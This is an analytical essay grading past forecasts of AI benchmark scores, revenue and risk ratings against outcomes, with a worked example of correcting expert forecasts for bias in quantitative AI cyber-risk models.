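Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for HLMI moved from 2059 to 2047. The 2022 forecast was 12 years too late only if HLMI arrives in 2047, in which case its signed error will be +0.39. If HLMI arrives in 2070, the error will be −0.26, and the researchers will have moved their forecast in the wrong direction.

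From 2016 to 2022, the dates given for the two questions about human-level AI moved in opposite directions. The HLMI date moved 2 years earlier, while the date for automating all occupations moved 26 years later. Both then moved earlier, but in 2024 they were still 56 years apart, and according to Portfolio, the survey's organizers say they don't know why the gap is so large. The wording of the question therefore makes a far bigger difference than the 19 years by which the HLMI date moved between 2016 and 2024.

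Repeated revisions in the same direction can be weak evidence of bias, because if forecasters use all the information they have, nobody should be able to predict which way they will revise next. The HLMI date moved earlier three times in a row, by 2, 12 and 5 years, which is consistent with researchers underreacting to progress. But three revisions in that direction would happen by chance one time in eight, and each survey had a different panel.

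An analyst also can't combine forecast revisions with graded tasks to get a larger sample, because errors can be measured only for the tasks. Shifting the 2024 HLMI forecast by the 2022 panel's error on narrow tasks would assume that the same bias applies to a far more distant question, and that ChatGPT's release hadn't already led researchers to correct it.

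## AI forecasts checked against results, 2021–2026

Since 2021, several groups have asked people to forecast how AI will score on particular tests by fixed dates. The fixed dates mostly avoid the censoring that makes the AI Impacts surveys hard to grade. Different panels have also answered similar questions in the same year, which helps separate changes over time from differences between people.

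### Test scores forecast before ChatGPT

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on each of four tests by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt (2023) explains in *AI forecasting two years in* that the two most notable were MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level. The other two tested whether AI could recognize what happens in a video and classify images altered to fool it. Between 60 and 70 people made forecasts on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy.

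Forecasters predicted that AI would score 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU in June 2022. The actual scores were 50.3% and 67.5%, both outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The video score was slightly higher than forecast (75.3% against 73.0%), while the score on images altered to trick AI was lower (66.6% against 70.4%).

The MATH forecasts came due on 30 June 2022, the same day a language model called Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50%. This made the signed error +1.94 in log-odds. If Minerva had come out a day later, the error would have been about −0.7, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic.

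Their forecasts for later years, 21% on MATH in 2023 and 52% in 2025, were also too low. The record reached 69.6% by June 2023, and a Metaculus question by Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, resolved at 94.8% for the end of 2024. If the same rules apply, the errors in log-odds were +2.15 for 2023 and at least +2.8 for 2025. But about 70% of the 2025 error was already present in June 2022, so the three MATH errors mostly reflect the same surprise.

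The Hypermind forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the prizes averaged only about $20 per person per question. The platform also limited how wide some of their distributions could be. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast by Samotsvety, a group with a good track record that didn't face those limits, and its members were surprised too, having given only about a 25% chance that the MATH record would be above 50% in 2026.

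Steinhardt had thought the 2021 forecasts for MATH were aggressive. In July 2022, shortly after Minerva came out, he published his own forecasts for June 2023. He was slightly too optimistic about MATH, where the result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and slightly too cautious about MMLU, where the result of 86.4% fell at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did about as well. Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU in June 2023 was 72.5%, an error of +0.88 in log-odds, and the result was far outside its distribution.

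Two results are too few to show that Steinhardt was well calibrated, but he had also published his reasons. He expected MMLU scores to rise mainly because companies would build larger models, and they did. For MATH, he listed several possible improvements, and most of them happened. He says he forgot that newer models would train on more data, and that a new model can be worse than an old one in some respects.

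The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants assigned to four AI results.

| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
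|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A test score can take many values, so the first three rows presumably give the probability of the actual score or anything higher. For a calibrated forecaster, that probability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100% and averages 50%, so 100% is the wrong benchmark for these averages. The Olympiad question asked for a year instead of a score, so censoring affects it.

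Without the Olympiad, the averages are 30% for the experts and 12% for the superforecasters. If the three test results were independent, a calibrated panel would average 30% or less about one time in eight, and 12% or less about one time in 120. The results weren't independent, because one new language model can raise the scores on all three tests. The experts' record is consistent with no bias. The superforecasters were probably too cautious.

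There were also few experts. On a question about human-level AI, for example, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* lists 5 AI specialists and about 30 superforecasters. The experts may have done better simply because they had heard about Minerva. In the first round of the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024, although Minerva reached 50% around the time of that round. Steinhardt notes that the superforecasters raised their forecasts considerably in the final round.

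### Test scores forecast after ChatGPT

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest asked 421 people, most of them recruited through its AI newsletter and social media, to forecast AI's progress to the end of 2025. The research organization Epoch AI analysed the results. Half of the participants expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, many years earlier than the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys did. Nearly three quarters said they had some experience in the field, but most of those had five years or less.

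The panel's median forecasts for two tests were almost exactly right. RE-Bench measures performance on machine-learning research tasks, on a scale where human experts score 1. The forecast was 1.1, and the best AI system scored 1.13. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%.

They did worse on the other three. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, they forecast 88% and the result was 80.9%. On OSWorld, a test of using a computer, they forecast 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity competition tasks, where they forecast 62% and the result was 82%.

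Some of these errors may have little to do with the speed of AI progress. Several forecasters expected AI companies to withhold high Cybench scores for fear of scrutiny, so they misjudged the companies rather than the technology. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after aren't strictly comparable. In February 2026, an OpenAI audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems found that at least 59% of them, or about 16% of the whole set, had tests that reject correct solutions. A score of 88% may therefore have been nearly out of reach, although Epoch AI had doubted that faulty questions were holding down scores.

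Even the almost perfect forecast for FrontierMath combined errors in opposite directions. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the record from 2% to about 25%. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result. The news reversed the direction of the panel's error within weeks, and the median of the later forecasts was about 10% above the result.

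Participants could also give 80% confidence ranges. Averaged over the five tests, 81% of these ranges contained the result, though only 70% did for Cybench. The panel was therefore well calibrated on test scores overall.

Staff of the AI Futures Project, known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, also took part. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of them finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Relative to other participants, one's weakest forecast was on SWE-bench Verified and the other two's were on RE-Bench, in each case because they expected too much progress. The project's grading of *AI 2027* also found that AI had progressed more slowly than the scenario predicted. But the staff did better than most participants on Cybench, where the crowd expected too little progress.

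Another panel made the opposite error at the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI researchers, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters. In its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time the institute published these forecasts. The signed error for 2026 is therefore at least +1.1.

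But a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. The record is also the highest score among many models, which makes a lucky result more likely. Even so, the forecasters were predicting the record, so they should have allowed for luck.

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. METR, a research organization, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and that the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the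 public. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which already exceeded the public's forecast and was within 10% of the experts'. The final errors will be known only after December 2026.

Ajeya Cotra's forecasting errors have already changed direction since ChatGPT's release. She came third in the AI Digest survey, although her forecasts of test scores for 2025 were somewhat too high overall. In January 2026 she made new forecasts for that year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that by early March her forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

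### Money, public opinion and laboratories

The AI Digest panel expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025. It reached $30.4 billion, so the forecast error was +0.64 on the natural logarithmic scale. Only 58% of the 80% ranges contained the outcome.

About half of this error may come from the questionnaire, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. If forecasters multiplied the starting figure by the growth they expected, the outdated figure contributed 0.31 to the error and unexpectedly fast growth contributed 0.33.

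The same people overestimated how much the public would worry. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. They also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. If the ratings were independent, a calibrated panel would see all three rise about 12% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of bias. OpenAI decides the ratings itself, so a rise depends partly on how cautious the company is.

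An older tournament shows how errors on different subjects can cancel out. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, commissioned 111 questions from Metaculus, of which 69 had resolved by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked where each outcome fell within the crowd's probability distribution. He found no bias across the questions as a whole, but the crowd had underestimated scores on AI tests and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers.

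Prieto doubts that every one of these questions measured AI progress. The computing questions, for instance, covered the total computing power of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. He also found that overoptimistic forecasts tended to be very wrong. When an outcome fell below the crowd's median, it was more likely to be below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts had been calibrated, the first would have been only a quarter as likely as the second.

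Climate technology progressed more slowly than participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament expected. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among domain experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and domain experts 0.60 million.

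The specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made the specialists more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The specialists' better results on AI may therefore reflect general optimism about technology in their own field rather than better judgment.

On average, individual participants, including superforecasters, did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. The median of all forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's, but it didn't outperform trend extrapolation either. Both rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Extending the trend would not have predicted Minerva's jump from 7% to 50%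 on MATH.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. One of these abilities was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, which AI did years before most of the experts expected.

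A later trial by the organization Active Site tested whether access to mid-2025 language models helped people do practical laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the result more accurately than biosecurity and virology experts. After seeing the result, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, which suggests that the models had helped less than they expected. An analyst who had raised forecasts of laboratory help because experts underestimated AI performance on the virology test would probably have made those forecasts less accurate.

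### The signed errors together

The table lists the AI forecasts that have both a median and an outcome. Errors are measured in log-odds for percentages and on a logarithmic scale for RE-Bench, revenue and task length.

| Forecast made | Panel | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Hypermind | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | +1.94 |
| 2021 | Hypermind | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | +0.44 |
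| 2021 | Hypermind | Video recognition, June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +0.12 |
| 2021 | Hypermind | Altered images, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −0.18 |
| 2021 | Hypermind | MATH, June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% | +2.15 |
| 2021 | Hypermind | MATH, June 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% | at least +2.8 |
| July 2022 | Hypermind | MMLU, June 2023 | 72.5% | 86.4% | +0.88 |
| around end of 2024 | AI Digest | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
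| around end of 2024 | AI Digest | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | −0.55 |
| around end of 2024 | AI Digest | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | +1.03 |
| around end of 2024 | AI Digest | OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | +0.57 |
| around end of 2024 | AI Digest | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | +0.03 |
| around end of 2024 | AI Digest | Revenue, end of 2025 | $16bn | $30.4bn | +0.64 |
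| around end of 2024 | AI Digest | Public concern, end of 2025 | 2% | 0.625% | −1.18 |
| late 2025 | Institute's experts | LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), 2026 | 14% | at least 33% | at least +1.1 |
| spring 2026 | Institute's experts | Task length at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | at least 3.1 hours | at least −0.09 |

Most of the errors are positive, but the rows are far from independent. Three are about MATH, and seven come from people who answered the same survey. The figures in the last two rows can still rise before the questions close, because a record can only go up.

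### Whether the bias changed when ChatGPT came out

Among one-year forecasts, the 2021 forecast for the MATH benchmark in June 2022 had the largest error. It resolved five months before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT can't have caused the error.

We can roughly compare the two periods using forecasts made about a year ahead. The average error was +0.58 for the four tests in the 2021 contest and +0.27 for the four tests scored in percentages in the AI Digest survey. The difference of 0.31 has a standard error of about 0.6, even if we treat all eight errors as independent. Without MATH, the 2021 average would be only +0.13. We can't tell from these data whether the bias on test scores rose, fell or stayed the same.

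The forecasters were also different. Hypermind's paid generalists made the 2021 forecasts, while the AI Digest participants followed AI closely and mostly expected it to transform the world soon. Hypermind's forecasters might have been much too cautious if they had answered the later survey. Comparing the two panels' errors therefore can't show whether either panel's bias changed over time.

Records of the same people at different times are more useful, but there are few of them. Hypermind's forecasters were too low on MMLU in both 2021 and 2022. Steinhardt was surprised by high forecasts in 2021 but made good forecasts in July 2022. Cotra was somewhat too optimistic about test scores for 2025 and too cautious about software engineering for 2026. None of these comparisons spans ChatGPT's release, so they can't rule out a change at that date, but they suggest that forecasters' errors can change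 considerably at other times.

The best evidence that ChatGPT marked a break in forecasting errors is the AI Impacts survey of 2022, whose respondents were surprised by several abilities that ChatGPT demonstrated a few months later. *Language models surprised us*, an essay Kelsey Piper co-drafted, also reports that progress in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. But a surprise caused mostly by one product is evidence of a break only if errors on later forecasts stay at a new level, and those errors range from −0.55 to more than +1 on test scores alone.

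A forecaster with a constant bias could produce a record like this if progress comes in jumps. The error is large and positive when an important model comes out before the deadline, as happened with Minerva on MATH, GPT-4 on MMLU and GPT-5.2 on LiveCodeBench Pro, and small or slightly negative otherwise. An analyst using the Kalman filter would mistake part of each jump for a change in bias, and would overcorrect the next forecast if no jump followed.

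The starting score may affect forecast error more than the date does. MATH began at 7% and the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro at about 7%, and both had errors above +1. Cybench began at 35%, with an error of +1.03. SWE-bench Verified began at 55%, or 72% after o3, and was the only test in the AI Digest survey on which the panel's forecast was too high. Forecasters may underestimate both how quickly scores rise from a low level and how hard the last few problems are. FrontierMath doesn't fit this pattern, since it began at 2% and had almost no error, but many of its forecasters had already seen o3's jump.

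### Differences between panels

Forecasters working at the same time, with much the same news, often made different errors. In mid-2022, Steinhardt's and the Metaculus crowd's forecasts were close to the MMLU result, while Hypermind's was far too low. In 2023, Steinhardt ranked himself and Metaculus above the AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, followed by the tournament's superforecasters and then Hypermind. The tournament's questions had not yet resolved, so he had to use newer Metaculus forecasts in place of the outcomes. Later results also showed that the experts did better than the superforecasters on AI.

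In 2025 some AI Futures Project staff expected too much progress on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, while the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected too little on LiveCodeBench Pro later that year. The subjects differ, so this comparison is less direct. But applying one "AI expert" correction to everyone would still be risky, because it could push an already optimistic forecast further from the truth.

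Surveying the same people repeatedly can help detect changes in forecasters' judgments. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in both mid-2025 and spring 2026. On a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Turnover can't explain this rise. It reflects revised forecasts and doesn't show that the earlier ones were wrong.

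Accuracy on short-range questions has so far been of little help in deciding whose long-range views to trust. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues also report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that four months of discussion, with incentives to persuade, barely moved either specialists or superforecasters towards the other side's view.

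The AI Digest results are similar. Participants who expected human-level AI after 2030 forecast the test scores slightly better than those who expected it sooner, but the difference was well within chance (p = 0.39). The AI Futures Project notes that the panel was about right on test scores and had a median date of 2030 for human-level AI, which "would naively indicate" that the world is on track for that date. However, people who agree about next year's scores can still disagree about how much those scores matter.

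The next large group of questions from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%.

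## Recalibrating AI experts: a worked example

Suppose an expert forecasts in October 2026 that the best AI system will score 50% on a test a year later. A risk analyst wants to correct this forecast using the errors in past forecasts. Two panels have made one-year forecasts of percentage scores whose results are now known: the 2021 Hypermind contest and the AI Digest survey from around the end of 2024.

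The analyst first converts every forecast and result to log-odds. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast of 88% becomes 1.99 and the result of 80.9% becomes 1.44, so the error (result minus forecast) is −0.55. The survey's other errors are +1.03 for Cybench, +0.57 for OSWorld and +0.03 for FrontierMath. The contest's errors are +1.94 for MATH, +0.44 for MMLU, +0.12 for video recognition and −0.18 for altered images.

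The following calculation is only an illustration, because the two panels had different members and the expert making the new forecast may not have been on either.

The survey also covered RE-Bench, whose scores aren't percentages. Epoch AI estimates that the highest possible score is about 1.82, so the forecast was 60% of the maximum and the actual score was 62%, an error of +0.07. Including RE-Bench would hardly change the results, so the analyst leaves it out.

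### Three estimates of the current bias

The analyst needs an estimate of the noise and a prior for the bias. Within each panel, the errors have a standard deviation of about 0.8, so the noise variance is 0.64. The prior for the bias has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, which means that before seeing any errors, the analyst is about two-thirds sure that a forecast of 50% should move by no more than 12 points in either direction.

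With equal weights, the eight errors add up to 3.40. The precision of the estimate is 1/0.25 + 8/0.64 = 16.5, and the estimated bias is (3.40/0.64)/16.5, or +0.32.

With a forgetting factor of 0.8 per year, the survey errors get a weight of 0.64 because the survey forecasts are about two years old, and the contest errors get a weight of 0.33 because the contest forecasts are about five years old. The prior keeps its full weight. The estimated bias is then +0.23.

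To account for a possible break, the analyst starts with a 50% probability that the bias changed when ChatGPT came out. If it did, only the survey errors count, and the estimate is +0.16. If it didn't, the estimate is +0.32 as before. The errors are about 1.4 times as probable without a break, so the probability of no break rises to 58%, and the weighted average of the two estimates is +0.26.

| Method | Estimated bias | Standard deviation of the bias | Corrected forecast | 80% range |
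|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior only | 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 23–77% |
| Equal weights | +0.32 | 0.25 | 58% | 32–80% |
| Forgetting factor of 0.8 | +0.23 | 0.32 | 56% | 29–79% |
| Possible break | +0.26 | 0.29 | 56% | 30–79% |

The three methods differ by only two points, while each range is almost 50 points wide. Nearly all of that width comes from noise, since the range would still be 33% to 79% even if the analyst knew that the bias was exactly +0.32.

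Even these ranges are too narrow for a single expert, because the errors come from panel medians, which average out much of the noise in individual forecasts. If the expert's individual noise has the same variance as the noise in the panel's errors, the equal-weight range becomes 24% to 86%.

The choice of prior affects the answer more than the choice among the three methods does. With a prior standard deviation of 1, the equal-weight correction would be 60%, and with 0.25 it would be 55%.

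### How much depends on MATH

The next table repeats the calculation with different forgetting factors, with and without the MATH error.

| Yearly forgetting factor | Corrected forecast | Corrected forecast without MATH |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0% | 53.8% |
| 0.9 | 56.8% | 53.6% |
| 0.8 | 55.6% | 53.3% |
| 0.5 | 52.3% | 51.9% |

The forgetting factor matters mainly because it determines how much weight MATH gets. Without MATH, the correction is between two and four points whatever the factor. If Minerva had come out a day later, the MATH error would have been about −0.7, and the equal-weight correction would have been 52% instead of 58%.

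This isn't a good reason to drop MATH. Dropping it would cut the estimated noise from about 0.8 to less than 0.6 and narrow the equal-weight range to 36–72%. But sudden jumps in test scores are a real part of AI progress, and a range that leaves out the largest one on record will probably be too narrow.

The survey's positive average also depends on one question. Without Cybench, the other three errors average only +0.02.

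Some of the errors also depend on how the results were measured. Epoch AI first recorded the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later revised it to 72.6%, which raised the error from +0.27 to +0.57. For FrontierMath, the survey gave forecasters a starting score of about 25%, from OpenAI's own test of its o3 model. The question resolved on Epoch AI's figures, in which o3's highest score was 18.7%. If forecasters had OpenAI's measurements in mind, their forecast of 40% corresponds to about 32% on Epoch AI's figures, and the error was +0.4 instead of +0.03. Both differences are about as large as the bias the analyst is trying to estimate.

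### Scores and event probabilities

The analyst can't apply the +0.32 shift to the probability of an event, because a test score describes what an AI system can do, while a probability describes how sure the forecaster is. Both run from 0 to 100% and can be expressed as log-odds, but an error of 0.32 means something different for each.

Suppose the expert's median forecast for a test score is 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in log-odds. The expert's probability that the score will exceed 80% is then 4.2%. If the analyst shifts the whole distribution up by 0.32 in log-odds, the median rises to 58% and the probability of exceeding 80% rises to about 9%, an increase of more than 0.8 in log-odds. Adding 0.32 directly to the log-odds of the 4.2% probability would have raised it to less than 6%.

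The right shift in the probability also depends on the expert's confidence. With a standard deviation of 0.4 instead of 0.8, the same correction would raise the chance of exceeding 80% from 0.03% to 0.4%, a shift of 2.7 in log-odds.

When an event depends directly on a test score, the analyst should correct the score distribution and calculate the event's new probability from it. Most events in a risk model don't depend directly on a test score. For example, no test score determines whether a criminal group breaks into a company's network, so correcting that probability requires a record of similar events.

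### What three yes-or-no outcomes can support

The AI Digest survey provides a very small record of this kind. Its forecasts put the three rises in OpenAI's risk ratings at 60%, 30% and 65%. If the correct log-odds equal the stated log-odds plus a constant shift, and the analyst uses the same prior as before, the estimated shift is +0.31. Its standard deviation falls only from 0.50 to 0.46. The 80% range runs from −0.3 to +0.9, and there is about a 25% chance that the true shift is negative.

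A fourth question, on AI's ability to persuade, had a median forecast of 40% but never resolved because OpenAI removed the category. A "yes" would have raised the estimated shift to +0.42, and a "no" would have lowered it to +0.21.

These outcomes do make a very large bias in the other direction unlikely. If the log-odds had been too high by 2, the correct probabilities would have been about 17%, 5% and 20%, and the chance of three rises would have been less than 1 in 500.

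But even the estimate of +0.31 may have little to do with AI progress. OpenAI's criteria for weapons were met if a model could either help an expert develop a new kind of threat or help people with basic training create a known one. Epoch AI found that many forecasters argued against the first possibility, but the second apparently led to the higher rating. Forecasters who focus on the harder of two alternatives will give probabilities that are too low, but this mistake won't recur on a question with only one criterion.

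Estimating a shift to within 0.3 takes about 44 independent outcomes if the probabilities are near 50%. If they are near 5%, it takes about 230, because most outcomes will be "no" whether or not the forecasts are biased. Many events in risk models are rare, so their probabilities are the hardest to correct from experience.

### Experts who have already adjusted

The analyst's correction assumes that the expert still has the old bias, but AI experts hear about past forecasts too. During the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, one participant cited the MATH result in Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating future progress. Anyone who then added the contest's error to that participant's forecasts would have corrected for at least part of the same mistake twice.

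Correcting a forecast for an old error can make it much worse. Steinhardt's next forecast for MATH was 70%, slightly above the actual score of 69.6%. Adding the old error of +1.94 would have raised the forecast to 94%.

Some people adjust too far on their own. The analyst who graded the AI Digest survey for Epoch AI admits to having been too impressed by o3's jump on FrontierMath. The analyst expected a score clearly above 50% by the end of 2025 and thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast. The result was 40.7%, so correcting the forecast further upward would have made it worse.

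Other people adjust too little. The tournament's superforecasters raised their MATH forecasts in the final round, but not by enough. Experts may therefore still be biased after hearing about their errors.

If the old bias was b and the expert has since removed a fraction f of it, the remaining bias is (1 − f)b. Applying the full correction leaves a bias of −fb, which is an improvement only if f is less than one half. If the analyst thinks the expert is equally likely to have adjusted fully or not at all, the best shift is half the old bias. In the equal-weight example, that would move the forecast to 54% instead of 58%.

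The analyst can also ask whether the expert knows how similar forecasts turned out, whether knowing this changed the forecast, and what the forecast would have been without that knowledge. Suppose the expert says, "I would have said 40%, but people keep underestimating AI, so I said 50%." The expert has already added 0.41 in log-odds, which is more than any of the three corrections above, so the analyst should leave the forecast alone.

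It's better to ask after writing down the forecast, because the questions may prompt an adjustment. The answers won't be fully reliable, since people often don't know exactly why they chose a number, but even a rough answer is better than guessing f.

### Shifting or widening

When the direction of the bias is unclear, the analyst can allow for either direction by widening the range without moving its center. With the forgetting factor, the analyst would keep the forecast at 50% and give a range of about 24% to 76%, instead of moving the forecast to 56% with a range of 29% to 79%.

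The main argument for widening is that a shift in the wrong direction adds more squared error than a shift in the right direction removes. Suppose the bias is either +b or −b, and the analyst shifts the forecast by +b. If the bias is +b, the shift removes a squared error of b². If the bias is −b, the shift doubles the error, raising the squared error from b² to 4b², an increase of 3b². The full shift therefore reduces expected squared error only if the probability of a positive bias, p, is above 75%.

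A partial shift can still help if p is lower. The best shift is (2p − 1)b, which is half of b when p is 75% and a fifth of b when p is 60%. The three methods above already allow for this, because the prior pulls their estimates towards zero.

For test scores, the probability of a positive bias is about 90% with equal weights, 76% with the forgetting factor, and 66% with the forgetting factor and without MATH. If the model is right, shifting reduces the expected squared error by only 13% with equal weights, 6% with the forgetting factor, and 2% with the forgetting factor and without MATH.

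There is a reasonable case for raising a 50% forecast to about 55% if the expert hasn't already adjusted. The evidence is weaker for the probability of a harmful event. The three risk ratings give a 75% chance that the shift should be positive, but only if experts' biases about OpenAI's decisions carry over to forecasts of, for example, criminals' success rates. There is little reason to believe they do, so widening the forecast without shifting it is the better default.

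### Putting the correction into a risk model

Murray and colleagues' method for AI risk models depends heavily on expert estimates like these. For each number, experts give their best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. They then discuss their answers and estimate again. Murray and colleagues fit probability distributions to each expert's final answers and run thousands of simulations. In each run, they pick one expert at random, with equal probability, and draw all the numbers from that expert's distributions.

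*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks built with this method. Nine security experts supplied estimates for one model, and language models acting as experts supplied estimates for the other eight.

The elicitation procedure in these models includes forecasting advice, simple calibration exercises and superforecasters who question the experts' reasoning. It doesn't adjust estimates for past errors or give more weight to experts with better records. This is understandable, since few of these experts have resolved forecasts about AI-assisted attacks.

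The checks that Murray and colleagues did carry out can't detect a shared bias. In one, they tested whether experts who were far from the group's average also gave wider ranges. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts and averaged 0.38. But as the researchers point out, the whole group could be far from the truth. In another check, the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, who objected to all three. A reviewer with the same bias as the panel would have no reason to object to biased estimates.

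An analyst could add a correction to such a model without changing its structure. Suppose an expert gives a step in an attack a 50% chance of success, with an 80% range of 40% to 60%. The table shows the result of widening this range to allow for an unknown bias with a standard deviation of 0.5, and of using the estimate from the three risk ratings instead.

| Treatment | Central estimate | 80% range |
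|---|---|---|
| As elicited | 50% | 40–60% |
| Widened only | 50% | 32–68% |
| Shifted by +0.31 and widened | 58% | 40–74% |

The analyst can use the second row as the main estimate and the third as a sensitivity test. A fuller test would move the center across the whole 80% range of the shift, from −0.3 to +0.9, which gives central estimates from 43% to 71%. If a decision is the same across that range, the analyst doesn't need a more precise estimate of the bias.

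If the same experts estimate several steps, the analyst should assume that they share a bias across the steps. In each simulation run, the analyst draws one shift and adds it to the log-odds of every elicited probability. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, so the whole attack succeeds 3.1% of the time. With a shared bias whose standard deviation is 0.5, the 80% range for the whole attack is 0.5% to 12%. If the analyst mistakenly draws a separate shift for each step, the shifts partly cancel and the range shrinks to roughly 1% to 5%.

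Widening also raises the expected damage. Suppose the estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack share a bias with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the natural-log scale. If the bias follows a bell curve centered on zero, allowing for it leaves the median damage unchanged but multiplies the expected damage by about 3, because the high outcomes rise by more than the low ones fall. An analyst who reports expected damage should therefore show how much of it comes from the widening.

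The language models would need a separate correction. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower than the experts'. A 70% difference is a gap of 1.2 on the logarithmic scale, much larger than any shift in this example. Nobody yet knows which group is closer to the truth, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the models' exact numbers for now.

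### From benchmarks to harms

We could forecast test scores perfectly and still not know how much harm they imply. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked security experts how likely a criminal group would be to succeed at creating malware with help from language models of different abilities. The baseline without a language model was 25%. The experts estimated 30% to 35% with the models available at the time, and 40% to 65% with one that could solve even the hardest Cybench tasks.

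Much of the disagreement was between two discussion groups. One thought a model able to solve such hard problems would greatly help criminals, many of whom have limited technical skills. The other thought the tasks were too neat and isolated to indicate much about real malware, which involves many connected problems. The gap between 40% and 65% is 1.0 in log-odds, about three times the largest correction estimated from the eight test scores. Settling this disagreement would therefore improve an estimate of harm more than recalibrating the test forecasts would.

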